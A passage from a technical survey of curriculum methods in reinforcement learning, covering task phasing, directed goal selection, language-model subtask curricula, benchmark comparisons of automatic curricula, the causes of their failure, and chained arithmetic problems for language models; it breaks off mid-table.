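Outside a simulator, the agent often cannot be placed in the middle of a task. *Task Phasing* (Bajaj, Sharon and Stone, 2022) starts every episode in the usual place and has a demonstrator choose most of the actions at first. The demonstrator is a policy learned by imitating recorded attempts, which need not be very good. At each step the agent acts with probability β and the demonstrator acts otherwise, and β rises from 0 to 1 during training. When β is 0.1, the agent chooses about 30 of the actions in a 300-step episode and has to work out the effects of only those.

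This version, called temporal phasing, suits tasks in which the demonstrator can repair the agent's mistakes. Bajaj and colleagues give the example of a robot that must carry an object in its gripper, where the demonstrator cannot undo a drop. If the agent opens the gripper by accident in 1% of the steps it controls, the robot still holds the object after 30 such steps in 74% of episodes, but after 300 in only 5%. The reward therefore becomes rare again as β rises and the agent controls more steps.

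A second version, reward phasing, gives the agent control of every step and changes the reward instead:

R = (1 − β) × Rᵈ + Rᶠ

Here Rᶠ is the sparse reward of the target task, and Rᵈ is a dense reward that a program infers by looking for one that would explain the demonstrations. Unlike potential-based shaping, Rᵈ can change which policy is best. Rᵈ is gone by the end of training, but the agent may have learned a habit that is hard to unlearn. For instance, in a capture-the-flag game, a dense reward that favours guarding the agent's own flag makes it hard to learn to steal the opponent's.

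Bajaj and colleagues prove that phasing reaches the best policy for the target task if β rises in small enough steps and the best policy changes smoothly as it rises. An imperfect demonstrator can make the best policy change abruptly. In one of their examples, the best first move switches from right to left as β passes one half, however small the steps. Rewarding the agent for keeping some randomness in its actions smooths the change, and their experiments include such a reward. On three simulated tasks with sparse rewards, standard RL failed, while task phasing reached higher final performance than earlier methods that used curricula, demonstrations or both.

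### Goals in the direction of the target

Curricula that set goals instead of starting points usually favor reachable goals that the agent has seldom visited, so the agent learns to reach places in every direction. This is wasteful if the agent only needs to reach one place. *DISCOVER* (Diaz-Bone, Bagatella and colleagues, 2025) adds a preference for goals that lie on the way to the target.

Their agent trains several value networks. Each one estimates V(s, g), which is minus the number of steps the agent needs to get from state s to goal g, so nearby goals have higher values. The average of the networks serves as the estimate, and their disagreement, σ, as a measure of uncertainty. At the start of each episode the agent picks, from all the states it has ever reached, the goal g with the highest score:

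α × [V(s₀, g) + σ(s₀, g)] + (1 − α) × [V(g, g\*) + σ(g, g\*)]

Here s₀ is the start and g\* is the target. The first bracket favours goals that the agent can reach, but not yet reliably. The second favours goals that are close to the target or whose distance from it is still uncertain. Suppose the target is 100 steps east, and the agent can walk 20 steps east or west. If the networks' uncertainty is the same for both goals, the first bracket is the same too. For the eastern goal, the second bracket is −80 plus the uncertainty. For the western goal, it is −120 plus the same uncertainty, so the agent goes east.

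The weight α adjusts automatically so that the agent reaches its chosen goal in about half of its episodes. α rises when the agent fails more often than that, so it picks easier goals, and falls when the agent succeeds more often, so it picks goals nearer to the target.

Hindsight experience replay, a common technique in goal-reaching tasks, lets an agent learn something about where the target lies before ever reaching it. After each episode, the algorithm relabels stored experience as if the goal had been a state that the agent did reach. The networks can then learn about distances between places from every episode, and they extend this to places the agent has not seen. The uncertainty terms protect against a wrong first guess because they keep drawing the agent to places where the networks' estimates differ.

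Diaz-Bone and colleagues prove, under simplifying assumptions, that the number of episodes before the target comes within reach grows in proportion to the target's distance from the start and does not depend on the size of the whole space. Undirected exploration has to cover the whole space, and a space 10 cells wide in each direction has 100 cells in two dimensions and a million in six. The strongest assumption, that value is a linear function of known features, does not hold for neural networks.

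The experiments used a simulated four-legged robot in a maze, a robot arm that moves a cube, and a point that moves through random mazes of two to six dimensions. Diaz-Bone and colleagues compared DISCOVER with four other rules:

- always pursue the target itself
- pick any state reached so far with equal probability
- pick the least visited state that the agent can reach (a method called MEGA)
- use DISCOVER's own formula without the second bracket

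Across ten runs of each method, DISCOVER learned the difficult tasks fastest. In the point mazes, the undirected rules worked in two dimensions and consistently failed in more than three, while DISCOVER reached a 10% success rate in up to six dimensions within the 50-million-step limit. The most informative comparison is with the last rule in the list, which differs from DISCOVER only in ignoring the target, so the gap between them measures how much aiming at the target helps. On the arm, always pursuing the target did better than some of the undirected rules, which spent training time on cube positions unrelated to the task.

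DISCOVER did not need a precise estimate of the direction to the target. It could still solve high-dimensional mazes when the researchers replaced its learned estimate with the straight-line distance to a target position with random noise added. Using accurate prior knowledge instead, such as a value network trained on a simpler body in the same maze, made exploration only slightly faster. Methods that reward curiosity and choose no intermediate goals failed even on the easier versions of the tasks.

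DISCOVER requires a value network that generalises well, and training several such networks takes a lot of compute. This may rule it out for large models such as language models.

### Subtasks named by a language model

DISCOVER chooses its goals from states the agent has already visited. *LEACL* (2026), by Heravi, Ouyang and colleagues, takes its intermediate goals from a language model's general knowledge of how tasks break into steps. Its target tasks come from LIBERO, a benchmark of household jobs for a simulated robot arm, and the reward is 1 on completion and 0 otherwise.

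The language model, GPT-4o mini, first splits a task, such as putting a mug in a microwave and closing the door, into an ordered list of subtasks. It then writes each subtask in a formal planning language that states what must be true at the start and at the end. It also names quantities that make the subtask easier or harder, such as the position of a cabinet or how far a drawer must open, and lists settings for them in order of difficulty. A standard curriculum algorithm uses these settings to adjust the difficulty while the agent trains with PPO. This gives a curriculum within each subtask as well as a sequence of subtasks.

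The table gives success rates on the target tasks in per cent, averaged over five training runs. "Subtasks only" means people split the task and the agent received a sparse reward for each part, with no easier versions. "Dense rewards" adds hand-made rewards for progress within each subtask. In "human curriculum", people did everything the language model does in LEACL.

| Task | Target task only | Subtasks only | Dense rewards | Human curriculum | LEACL |
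|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open the bottom drawer | 0 | 0 | 99.4 | 99.8 | 99.8 |
| Put the bowl on the plate | 0 | 11.8 | 71.0 | 96.0 | 90.7 |
| Put the ketchup in the basket | 0 | 0 | 29.8 | 86.3 | 89.4 |
| Turn on the stove and put the pot on it | 0 | 8.2 | 21.1 | 79.7 | 60.6 |
| Put the mug in the microwave and close it | 0 | 0 | 0 | 89.0 | 75.9 |

Splitting the task was almost useless on its own. The agent failed completely even at opening a drawer, which has only two parts, because random movements rarely grasp the handle once the gripper is near the drawer. The number of parts is therefore a poor guide to whether an agent can learn them. Each part must be easy enough for the agent to succeed sometimes, and the easier versions made that possible.

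The dense rewards worked on the drawer but did worse as the tasks got harder. Heravi and colleagues say these rewards encouraged sloppy movements that made progress without meeting all the conditions for success. A reward that suited a bowl could also be wrong for a ketchup bottle. The results varied greatly between runs. The average of 29.8% on the ketchup task has a confidence interval of about 50 points on either side.

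People designed better curricula than LEACL's language model on three of the five tasks, although they needed several rounds of revision and the model needed none. These people were the researchers, who knew the tasks well. LEACL also needs people to supply the full vocabulary of conditions from which the model builds its subtasks. The agent receives the exact positions of objects instead of camera images. No baseline practised the easier versions in random order, so it is unclear how much the order contributed.

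### One hard goal, and no easier ones

So far, easier starts or goals have helped whenever the target was hard to reach. The clearest counterexample comes from Liu and colleagues, who gave an agent only one hard goal. They used the three simulated Sawyer arm tasks and the spiral maze on which random play never succeeded in hundreds of thousands of attempts.

Their agent uses contrastive RL, a method that learns which states tend to follow which actions. One network turns a state and an action into a list of numbers, φ(s, a), and another turns a possible future state into a list of the same length, ψ(g). Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results gives a score. Training works as follows:

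1. Take a state and an action from stored experience.
2. Pick a state that came later in the same episode. This is the true match.
3. Pick later states from elsewhere in the stored experience as false matches.
4. Adjust both networks so that the true match scores higher than the false ones.

After training, the score approximates the logarithm of how much more likely the agent is to reach g after taking action a in state s than to come across g in general. The method needs no reward because it learns from earlier and later states, which failed episodes also contain. The policy learns to choose actions that score highly for whatever goal it is given.

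In earlier work with contrastive RL, people supplied a range of goals for the agent to pursue while it collected experience. Liu and colleagues changed only the goals, having the agent pursue the hard target goal in every episode. They expected this to fail because the agent's scores for the target are little better than guesses until it has reached it, and nothing in the method explicitly encourages exploration.

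On average over five runs, the agent first succeeded after 3,197 attempts at putting the lid on the box, 9,329 at putting the block in the bin, 11,724 in the spiral maze and 15,895 at inserting the peg. It then reached considerably higher success rates on all four tasks than the same method with goals sampled uniformly from a human-designed set of easy, medium and hard goals.

The agent still learned simple skills before harder ones, though no one had ordered them. On the arm tasks it first learned to move its hand, then to nudge and slide the object, and finally to pick it up and place it. Agents trained with different random seeds found different solutions. In the bin task, one agent pushed the block against the wall and flicked it across, while another lifted it and set it down gently.

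The policy pursues a single hard goal while it collects experience, but its updates use many goals. When Liu and colleagues also restricted the updates to the hard goal, performance fell. Practice with other goals therefore still matters, and the agent does not simply specialise in the goal on which they test it. But this practice takes place during the updates, on experience the agent already has, so it requires no extra episodes.

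Success depends on the algorithm as much as on the single goal. Soft actor-critic, a common RL method, almost never succeeded with the single goal, whether rewards were sparse, sparse with hindsight experience replay, or dense. A method that proposes its own subgoals succeeded only in the spiral maze. Replacing the two networks with a single one that takes the state, action and goal together also made single-goal exploration ineffective. Liu and colleagues concluded that the learned representations drive the exploration, but they could not explain how.

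Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL*, offer an explanation. They prove that, under an assumption about how well training has aligned the two networks, the policy in effect maximises a hidden reward, which is the similarity between ψ(s) for the states it visits and ψ(g) for the goal. Exploration then proceeds in three stages:

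1. At the start, the network gives nearly every state the same representation, so every state looks like the goal.
2. The agent visits some of these states and does not find the goal. Training then makes their representations less similar to the goal's, and the agent moves on to states that still look like it.
3. Once the agent reaches the goal, the states along the successful path become more similar to it, and the agent follows that path again.

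The agent creates its own curriculum by ruling out places that do not contain the goal. This resembles the explorer on the cliff walk that remembers which actions have failed. Bastankhah and colleagues compare the agent with R-MAX, an older method that has performance guarantees and assumes every unvisited state is highly rewarding.

They tested the explanation by changing the representations directly. When they made a patch of a four-room maze look like the goal, the agent made detours into it, even in episodes where it later reached the real goal. When they gave one room the opposite of the goal's representation, the agent avoided that room and took another route. They also built a version without neural networks, in which each state has its own short list of numbers, and it solved the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. When they replaced the lists with a table that stores the similarity of each pair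 of states separately, learning took about a hundred times as many samples. Changing one state's list alters its similarity to every other state at once, whereas each table entry has to be learned separately.

This account may also explain why the easier goals did harm. In the four-room maze, an agent that pursued goals drawn uniformly from the whole space did not learn that the places it visited most were unlike the target, and it explored poorly. An agent that spends many episodes on easy goals probably rules out fewer places where the hard goal might be.

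The explanation comes partly from the same researchers as the original result, and it covers only goal-reaching tasks. It gives no guarantee on the number of samples needed, and in the worst case the agent has to search every state. When Liu and colleagues set an unreachable goal in a maze, an agent using this method headed towards it, got stuck and left many places unexplored.

The learning method may explain why this result differs from DISCOVER, where a baseline that always pursued the target did worse than a curriculum of nearer goals. That baseline learned with hindsight experience replay and an ordinary value network, and Liu and colleagues also found that a single goal fails with that kind of method. The main comparisons by Diaz-Bone and colleagues do not include contrastive RL, so they don't show whether directed goals would still help an agent that explores this well by itself.

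The counterexample is also limited because Liu and colleagues compared the single goal with an unordered mixture of goals, not with a schedule that moves from easy to hard as the agent improves. A mixture keeps using episodes on easy goals long after the agent has mastered them. The experiment shows that easier goals can waste experience when the algorithm already learns from failed episodes, but it does not test whether a well-timed curriculum would be faster than training on the single goal.

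### Opening the episode in stages

A time limit can work as a curriculum when the agent can stop at any point and still receive a meaningful score. Kwun, Bharadwaj and Ravi (2026) studied such a problem in *Classical State Preparation for Variational Quantum Algorithms via Reinforcement Learning*. Their agent builds a quantum circuit, which is a sequence of operations, called gates, on quantum bits. It fills the circuit's empty slots one at a time, choosing each gate from 24 options, and tries to give the finished circuit the lowest possible energy. Lower energy means a better solution to an optimisation problem. The agent receives its only reward at the end, and the largest circuit has 1,370 slots.

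For the longest tasks and those with the sparsest rewards, Kwun and colleagues limited episodes to 25% of their full length during the first quarter of training. They raised the limit to 50% until the halfway point and then removed it. The agent fills a circuit's slots with gates, and any slot it has not reached keeps a gate that does nothing, so a partly filled circuit is still valid and has its own energy. By contrast, a key-door-goal puzzle cut off after a quarter of its steps would give a reward of 0 almost every time.

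The agent was trained with and without this schedule on two benchmarks, three times each. Both benchmarks come from the medical problem of choosing a small set of informative genes. Accuracy is the energy the agent found divided by the lowest possible energy.

| Benchmark | Full length throughout | Length opened in stages |
|---|---|---|
| Dense rewards, many slots | 46% | 85% |
| Very sparse rewards | 6% | 45% |

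The gain did not come from extra experience. Both versions trained for the same number of episodes, and the agent made about 31% fewer decisions with the schedule because its early episodes were shorter. Kwun and colleagues' explanation is that the agent finds promising partial circuits while the search is still small, then concentrates on extending them. On the sparse benchmark, it found rewards during the short episodes that it would otherwise have missed. Moving from short to long episodes also guards against forgetting, as in Motwani and colleagues' model of chained steps, because every longer episode includes the first slots.

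The comparison on the dense benchmark used a smaller training budget than the main experiments because full-length training took so much computation. A schedule that speeds up early learning shows its largest gains when training is short, so the gain might shrink with a larger budget. Kwun and colleagues did not use the schedule on their other optimisation problems, where circuits had at most 275 slots. These included knapsack problems, where the goal is to find the most valuable set of items that fits within a limit, and the agent reached at least 92% accuracy on average on them without the schedule. Results on the sparse tasks varied widely from run to run, and on the sparse benchmark in the table the average stayed below half of the optimum even with the schedule.

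## Comparisons across many environments, and why curricula fail

Nearly every curriculum in the experiments so far was tested only on tasks that its inventors chose. Success on those tasks shows that a method can work, but gives little idea of how often it will. Researchers tend to choose tasks with the structure their method exploits, they tune its settings on those tasks, and they seldom publish the tasks on which it failed. RL's famous successes are little help in judging how often a method will work. Sullivan points out that many of them relied on curricula that experts designed by hand, or on self-play, in which the agent plays against copies of itself, so its opponents get stronger as it improves. A single-player game has no such opponents, and an expert may not know which tasks the agent should practise.

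A shared benchmark compares curriculum methods using the same learning algorithm, tasks, number of training steps and test, so any difference in the results comes from the curricula or from chance. Such comparisons are rare because researchers usually build the code for a curriculum into the training code of one project. Anyone who wants to try the curriculum elsewhere has to rewrite it, and if the rewritten version fails, the cause may be a mistake in the new code.

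*Syllabus* (Sullivan, Pégoud et al., 2024) describes a library that keeps the curriculum separate from the training code. The curriculum sends tasks to the environments and gets results back, and adding the library to an existing project takes a few lines of code. To check their versions of three published methods, the researchers ran them in the original projects, where the learning curves closely matched the originals. They then compared the methods in four environments, tuning each method separately for each environment. The final tests drew tasks uniformly, whatever the agents had trained on.

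### How the methods choose tasks

The baseline is uniform sampling. Prioritized level replay (PLR) instead favours tasks on which the agent's value network has recently made large errors. After an episode of T steps, the task receives the score

(1/T) Σₜ | δₜ + γλδₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + … |

where δₜ is the temporal-difference error at step t, and γ and λ are the same numbers as in eligibility traces. The sum between the bars measures how much better or worse the rest of the episode went than the network expected at step t, and the score is the average size of that surprise. A large surprise suggests that the agent still has something to learn, although it can also come from luck. PLR reserves some probability for tasks the agent has not played for a long time, because their scores may be out of date.

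Kanitscheider and colleagues built the learning-progress method for Minecraft. It favours tasks whose success rate is rising or falling. OMNI adds a language model, which starts with the tasks the agent does best and picks out the other tasks that are still interesting for an agent with that skill. The schedule drops the rest. For example, collecting eight pieces of coal is hardly interesting for an agent that reliably collects seven.

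Sampling for learnability is simpler. It gives each task a priority of p(1 − p), where p is the agent's success rate. The priority is 0.25 at a success rate of 50%, 0.09 at 10% or 90%, and 0 at 0% or 100%. The original version draws from a short list of the tasks with the highest priority, sometimes mixed with uniform sampling. Sullivan and colleagues also tried drawing all tasks in proportion to p(1 − p), which worked about as well and has fewer settings to tune.

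Tzannetos, Kamalaruban and Singla (2024), in *Proximal Curriculum with Task Correlations for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, derive a rule of this kind from a very simple learner. Each task has one step and two actions, of which the right one earns a reward of 1. The agent learns with REINFORCE, and its policy depends on a list of weights. The argument runs as follows:

1. The agent's expected reward on task c is p_c, its chance of choosing the right action. This chance changes with the weights at a rate of p_c(1 − p_c) × ψ_c, where ψ_c is a list of numbers describing how the right action differs from the wrong one in that task.
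2. An update on task c therefore moves the weights, on average, in the direction of ψ_c by an amount proportional to p_c(1 − p_c).
3. The effect on the target task g depends on how well this direction agrees with the one that would improve g. To a first approximation the gain on the target is

η × p_c(1 − p_c) × p_g(1 − p_g) × (ψ_c · ψ_g)

where η is the learning rate and the last factor is large when the two tasks call for similar behaviour. A good practice task is thus neither too hard nor too easy, and it resembles the target. Sampling by p(1 − p) alone ignores the resemblance, which does no harm if every task in the pool matters equally.

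The formula predicts the gain from only one update. If the agent never succeeds at the target, p_g is 0 and the predicted gain is 0 for every task, even though practicing easier tasks may be the only way to make the target reachable.

### Four environments, few winners

The table summarises how the methods of Sullivan and colleagues compared with uniform sampling.

| Environment | What the curriculum chooses | PLR | Learning progress | p(1 − p) |
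|---|---|---|---|---|
| Procgen | Game level | Better | Worse | About the same |
| Crafter | Task to complete | Better, but slow | Better | Best |
| NetHack | Seed of the game | About the same | Faster early, lower at the end | Faster early, lower at the end |
| Neural MMO | Map | No gain | No gain | No gain |

Procgen is a set of 16 video games that generate their own levels. On ten of them, agents trained on 200 levels for 25 million steps, with five runs per game, and were then tested on the full range of levels. PLR, which was developed on Procgen, was the only method to beat uniform sampling. Neither learning progress nor p(1 − p) did better than PLR on any game. On Dodgeball, only uniform sampling scored at all.

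Procgen games give a score instead of a pass or a fail, which may have hurt the methods that need a success rate. Sullivan and colleagues used the score, rescaled to between 0 and 1, as the success rate. An agent that reliably scores half the maximum on a level is then treated the same as one that succeeds half the time, so p(1 − p) gives that level top priority even if the agent has little left to learn there.

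Crafter is a small two-dimensional game modelled on Minecraft. The agent receives requests, such as collecting wood or making an iron pickaxe. The task pool held 15 main tasks, 90 that require the same things in larger numbers, and 1,024 that no agent can complete. Under uniform sampling, the agent barely beat a random policy. Each request expires after 300 steps and an episode lasts 1,500, so five impossible requests in a row use up the whole episode, as happens about 61% of the time.

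All the automatic methods soon learned to avoid the impossible tasks. PLR improved slowly, and sampling by p(1 − p) did significantly better than learning progress. Adding OMNI's language model to p(1 − p) did not improve it further. Crafter suits curricula unusually well because each achievement gives the agent the tools for the next one, and Sullivan and colleagues warn that few problems have such a convenient structure. The large share of impossible tasks also widens the gap between these methods and uniform sampling.

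NetHack is a text-based dungeon game that can take a person more than 50,000 steps to win. The curriculum chose the seed, the number that determines how the game generates its world. PLR did about as well as uniform sampling. Learning progress and p(1 − p) sped up early learning but led to lower final performance, so they would have looked best in a shorter experiment. Sullivan and colleagues explain that two games with the same seed can diverge after a few steps, so the seed has little influence on how hard the game is.

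In Neural MMO, 128 agents share a world in which they gather resources, trade and fight. No method of choosing maps did well compared with uniform sampling, probably because the other agents affect the difficulty more than the map does. A hand-made curriculum of five stages was more useful. It rewarded agents for goals such as surviving, eating, travelling far and equipping items, with harder goals in later stages, and moved to the next stage once the average return over 1,000 episodes reached 0.75. These agents did better on several measures than agents trained with the game's usual survival reward, such as gathering and equipping more weapons, though they also died in attacks more often.

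That result does not show that the order of the stages helped, since the hand-made curriculum also changed the reward. It gave partial credit, so an agent with the goal of surviving 100 steps earned half the reward after 50. The measures are also hard to interpret. Fewer deaths from starvation may mean that agents got better at finding food, or that other agents kill them first.

Across the four environments, most methods did poorly outside the one where their inventors had tested them. The results can't separate a bad match between method and environment from a bad choice of what to vary, because the curriculum chose the agent's task in Crafter but the starting conditions in the other three. Sullivan and colleagues suggest that in complex games, curricula over rewards or opponents may work better than curricula over starting conditions. For a new problem, they recommend starting with the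 version that draws all tasks in proportion to p(1 − p).

### Causes of failure

Controlled experiments by other researchers help to explain such results. The table lists six causes of failure and a remedy for each.

| Cause | What goes wrong | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty measured on the wrong axis | Steps that look small are large for the agent, or the "easy" tasks are harder | Measure distance by what the agent must do, or let its results set the order |
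| Skills that do not transfer | The agent improves at practice tasks but not at the target | Favour tasks that resemble the target |
| Impossible tasks | Most episodes give no reward | Give low priority to tasks whose success rate stays at zero |
| Tasks already mastered | Rewards are high but the policy hardly changes | Give low priority to tasks with a success rate near 100% |
| A noisy selection signal | The schedule becomes nearly random | Use fresh estimates, and check that the signal varies with the tasks |
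| Forgetting | Old skills decay after the schedule moves on | Keep testing old tasks, and return to them when success falls |

### Difficulty on the wrong axis

Klink, D'Eramo and colleagues (2023) isolated this cause in *On the Benefit of Optimal Transport for Curriculum Reinforcement Learning*, using a gridworld of 20 × 20 tiles. A long wall separates the agent from the target goals, and the agent earns a reward only when it reaches its goal. The curriculum gradually moves the goal from nearby positions to the target ones.

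The experiments tested two schedules. CURROT moves its training tasks towards the target tasks in small steps and includes only tasks on which the agent already reaches a chosen return. GRADIENT fixes the whole path in advance and moves along it whenever the average return is high enough. Both need a definition of the distance between two goals to determine which goals are intermediate. The table gives the average return on the target goals over 20 runs, for three definitions of distance.

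| Distance between two goals | CURROT | GRADIENT |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest walking route | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| Difference in the best possible return | 0 | 0.55 |
| Straight line | 0 | 0.01 |

Two tiles on opposite sides of the wall are close in a straight line, but the agent has to walk a long way round between them. A schedule that uses straight-line distance therefore jumps across the wall and gives the agent a goal it does not know how to reach. The difference in return fails because goals ten steps to the left and ten steps to the right have the same best return, so this measure treats them as the same task although they require opposite actions. When Klink and colleagues made CURROT spread its goals more widely, it recovered to between 0.38 and 0.45 with this measure, but no such adjustment made it recover with the straight-line distance.

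The order of difficulty can also be the reverse of what the designer expects. *Learning Progress Driven Multi-Agent Curriculum* (Zhao, Li and Pajarinen, 2022) studied tasks in which a team shares one reward and the curriculum varies the team's size. Earlier curricula of this kind usually went from few agents to many, on the assumption that small teams learn more easily.

In one of their tasks, eight agents must cover eight landmarks, and the team earns nothing until it covers at least four. A curriculum that started with fewer agents and added more made the reward rarer at first, because a small team is less likely to cover four landmarks by chance. Over five runs, agents trained this way learned nothing useful, and neither did agents trained only on the full task. The task is easier with more agents, since a large enough team could cover every landmark by moving at random. Drawing the team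 size at random, with an average of about 11, worked well.

The result reverses again in a matrix game where each of N players picks one of N actions and the team earns a reward only if all the choices differ. Two players choosing at random succeed half the time, while ten succeed about once in 2,756 attempts. The few-to-many schedule eventually solved the ten-player game, but direct training did not.

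Larger teams may also make credit assignment harder. In a StarCraft battle with five units a side and a reward only for winning or losing, one schedule began with up to 15 agents and steadily reduced the number. The agents did learn, but more slowly and less well than under schedules that adapted to their results. Zhao and colleagues suspect that with so many agents on the team, it was hard to tell whose actions had won the battle. Adding agents to make rewards more frequent may therefore make each reward less informative.

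### Skills that do not transfer

An agent can make steady progress on its curriculum without getting closer to the target. Klink and colleagues observed this in a gridworld where the agent must fetch a key, unlock a door and pick up a box in the next room. The curriculum set the starting state, including where the objects were and whether the door was open, which gave 81,920 possible tasks. CURROT and GRADIENT used a hand-made distance that accounted for the door and the key. They began with the agent directly in front of the box and worked backwards, and all 20 runs of each method learned the target tasks.

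Agents trained with three other automatic curricula, including PLR, learned more slowly than agents trained directly, which succeeded in only some runs. With one of the three curricula, the agent never earned a reward on the target tasks. At least 7% of PLR's samples came from target tasks, and in about half of its runs the agent learned to solve the ones PLR replayed. But these were a small fraction of the target tasks, and success on them did not carry over to the rest. PLR has no information about which tasks the researchers care about, so much of the agent's experience came from irrelevant tasks.

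Tzannetos and colleagues tested the value of that information more directly. They used six kinds of MiniGrid task and chose the hardest as the target. In the target task, the agent must clear an obstacle from a locked door before it can fetch a box. Three of the other kinds, including crossing lava and dodging moving obstacles, made up 75% of the training pool, although the target requires neither skill. Only about one training task in twelve was of the target kind.

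Their schedule uses the full formula from their derivation. It estimates resemblance from a list of the skills each task requires, and uses the agent's value network to estimate the agent's chance of success. Across 20 runs, it beat all the other methods by a large margin, including a version without the resemblance term. On a walking task where every kind of terrain counted equally in the final test, the versions with and without that term did about equally well.

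Some tasks resemble the target only on the surface. In BabyAI, for example, pairing a one-object maze with a maze of several objects didn't help, although a similarity measure that compared only the mazes would have selected that pairing.

### Impossible tasks

To avoid impossible tasks, a curriculum has to distinguish them from tasks the agent cannot do yet, but the agent fails equally often at both. Learning progress and p(1 − p) give both kinds a priority of zero. The schedule therefore has to keep testing them occasionally, which takes more episodes as the pool grows. At four episodes per task, one round of tests of Crafter's 1,129 requests would take about 4,500 episodes.

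Klink and colleagues measured how much impossible tasks hurt learning in a maze where the agent must reach a goal to within a given tolerance. The final test uses the tightest tolerance, and many of the goals lie inside walls. With a loose tolerance, the agent can succeed at such a goal by standing next to the wall, so tightening the tolerance makes these tasks impossible. GRADIENT tightened it for all goals on a fixed schedule, so it trained on impossible tasks in more and more episodes. CURROT kept a loose tolerance for goals inside the walls and learned much better. An agent that trained only on the feasible goals beat both, although a designer seldom knows in advance which goals are feasible.

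Tzannetos and colleagues used a version of the same maze and found that training only on the target tasks did worse than every curriculum and worse than uniform sampling.

### Tasks already mastered

The other extreme is a task that the agent always completes. In the landmark task of Zhao and colleagues, a very large team earns the maximum reward however its members move, so the policy gradient is zero. A schedule that favors high returns will keep choosing large teams. Zhao and colleagues instead chose the team size based on how large the value network's errors were, and their agents learned faster.

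Even a schedule that moves on when the agent reaches a chosen average success rate can go wrong. If the required average is 50%, the schedule can meet it with tasks the agent solves half the time, or with an equal mixture of tasks it always solves and tasks it never solves. Klink and colleagues show that an earlier method, SPRL, can produce such a mixture and skip the tasks of medium difficulty that would teach the agent most. CURROT avoids this by applying its threshold to each task instead of to the average.

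In one version of a test where a robot walks along a track with obstacles, about half of the tasks have no obstacles and so are trivial. GRADIENT, which ended up sampling all tasks uniformly, did slightly worse than a random curriculum, though the difference could be due to chance. CURROT concentrated on obstacles at the limit of the robot's ability and had the best average performance over 32 runs. The schedule of Tzannetos and colleagues also avoided the flat tracks late in training.

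### Signals that are mostly noise

An automatic curriculum is limited by the signal it uses to choose tasks. *Causal-Paced Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Cho, Im and colleagues, 2025) adds to CURROT a measure of how unfamiliar each task is. Groups of ten neural networks learn to predict how a task works, for example which state will follow an action. If their predictions differ widely, the task probably works differently from those the agent has practised, and the curriculum favours it.

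This helped in a task where the agent must steer through a gate of varying position and width to reach its goal. The average return over ten runs was 6.17 near the end of training, compared with 5.6 for CURROT alone. Moving the gate changes where the agent can go, so the networks have differences to detect.

The measure hurt performance in a sparse-reward test where the agent had to reach a goal in a square arena with a large block in the middle. The tasks differed only in the position of the goal. Over ten runs, the new method succeeded less often than CURROT. Cho and colleagues conclude that without real differences between tasks, the disagreement between the networks was mostly noise, which made the method a less reliable version of CURROT.

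They did not measure the noise in this arena, so their explanation rests on a separate experiment with simulated blocks. There, disagreement about the next state rose steadily as the tasks became more different, while disagreement about the sparse rewards followed no pattern. The method has produced mixed results elsewhere. On a walking task in which many obstacles were too high to cross, its average return was about 131 midway through training but only 102 at the end, compared with 124 for CURROT. That test had three runs.

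A curriculum can lose its benefit when the signal it relies on is out of date. Sullivan and colleagues delayed the value errors that PLR uses on Procgen. The longer the delay, the worse PLR did, until it was nearly equivalent to uniform sampling. PLR also did worse than uniform sampling when they paired it with a variant of PPO that updates its value network less often. Tripling the number of value updates only brought it level with uniform sampling. A curriculum's success may thus depend on details of the learning algorithm that seem unrelated to it.

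### Forgetting, and learning less later

The clearest case of forgetting is still the cycles that Kanitscheider and colleagues saw in Minecraft. CURROT partly protects against forgetting because it keeps sampling target tasks that the agent has mastered while it moves the remaining tasks forward.

Performance can also drop suddenly in training on a single task, however, so a drop during a curriculum is not proof of forgetting. Sullivan took agents at various points in training, changed their weights by increasing amounts in the direction of the policy gradient, and measured the return each time. In many environments, the return at some points in training held steady or rose with small changes, then fell by more than half with larger ones. One update that is slightly too large can therefore badly damage a policy, whatever the order of the tasks. Comparing the agent with one that trains on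 a fixed set of tasks would show how much the schedule contributes.

Early training on easy tasks might also leave the network less able to learn, so that more practice on hard tasks would not undo the harm. One result from Sullivan and colleagues fits this pattern. They trained two agents to balance a pole on a moving cart, one with a curriculum that began with a narrow range of starting positions and widened it, and the other with the full range throughout. The agent with the curriculum learned a strong policy at first, but its final performance was worse than the other agent's.

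This is weak evidence for lasting harm. Direct training reliably solves this very easy task, so the curriculum had little to offer. The agent may also have kept habits that suited the easy starting positions, which is a failure of transfer and does not require any loss of ability to learn. A researcher could separate the two explanations by training both networks and a newly initialised one on the same unfamiliar task and comparing how fast they learn. If the network from the curriculum learned more slowly than the new one even on a task where its old habits were irrelevant, the easy start would have reduced its ability to learn.

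## Experiments with language models on chained problems

Researchers can set the exact number of dependent steps in a written problem by linking short questions so that each answer is used in the next. In games, longer tasks usually differ from shorter ones in other ways too, such as having a larger map or more kinds of object. The agent in these experiments is a language model that learned to read and calculate during pretraining on large amounts of text, so the experiments test how length affects an agent that can already handle a single step.

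The model writes its solution one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token counts as an action. A program then checks the final answer. Most of the experiments below use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a policy-gradient method in which the model attempts the same problem several times. GRPO scores each attempt by how far its reward is above or below the group's average, so if every attempt fails, the model learns nothing from that problem.

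### Five arithmetic problems in a row

Motwani and colleagues tested their theory on GSM8K, a collection of school arithmetic problems. They chained problems together by replacing a number in each one after the first with the answer to the one before. In one chain, the model works out what a babysitter earned ($10), then how much more Betty needs for a wallet that costs ten times that amount ($5), then how many pages James writes in a year if he sends two friends a letter of that many pages twice a week (1,040). The reward depends only on the final answer.

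The starting model, a version of Qwen 2.5 with 3 billion parameters, solved 82.8% of single problems. If its errors were independent, it would solve 68.5% of two-problem chains and 39% of five-problem chains, but it solved only 35.1% and 3.6%. One of its failed attempts suggests that it had trouble keeping track of earlier results, which a single problem doesn't require. The model answered the first three problems correctly, and the third answer, 20, should have been the number of gallons of root beer in the fourth. Instead, it made up a calculation, 20 ÷ 4, and carried on with 5 gallons.

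The curriculum trained the model on chains of one problem, then two, and so on up to five, with 200 updates per length and 16 attempts per update. Three baselines used the same amount of compute: one trained only on single problems, one only on five-problem chains, and one on a uniform mixture of lengths. The table gives the percentage of test chains solved. No model was trained on chains of more than five problems.

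| Training | 1 problem | 2 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.8 | 35.1 | 20.1 | 3.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Single problems only | 86.8 | 37.1 | 21.4 | 3.9 | 0.3 | 0 |
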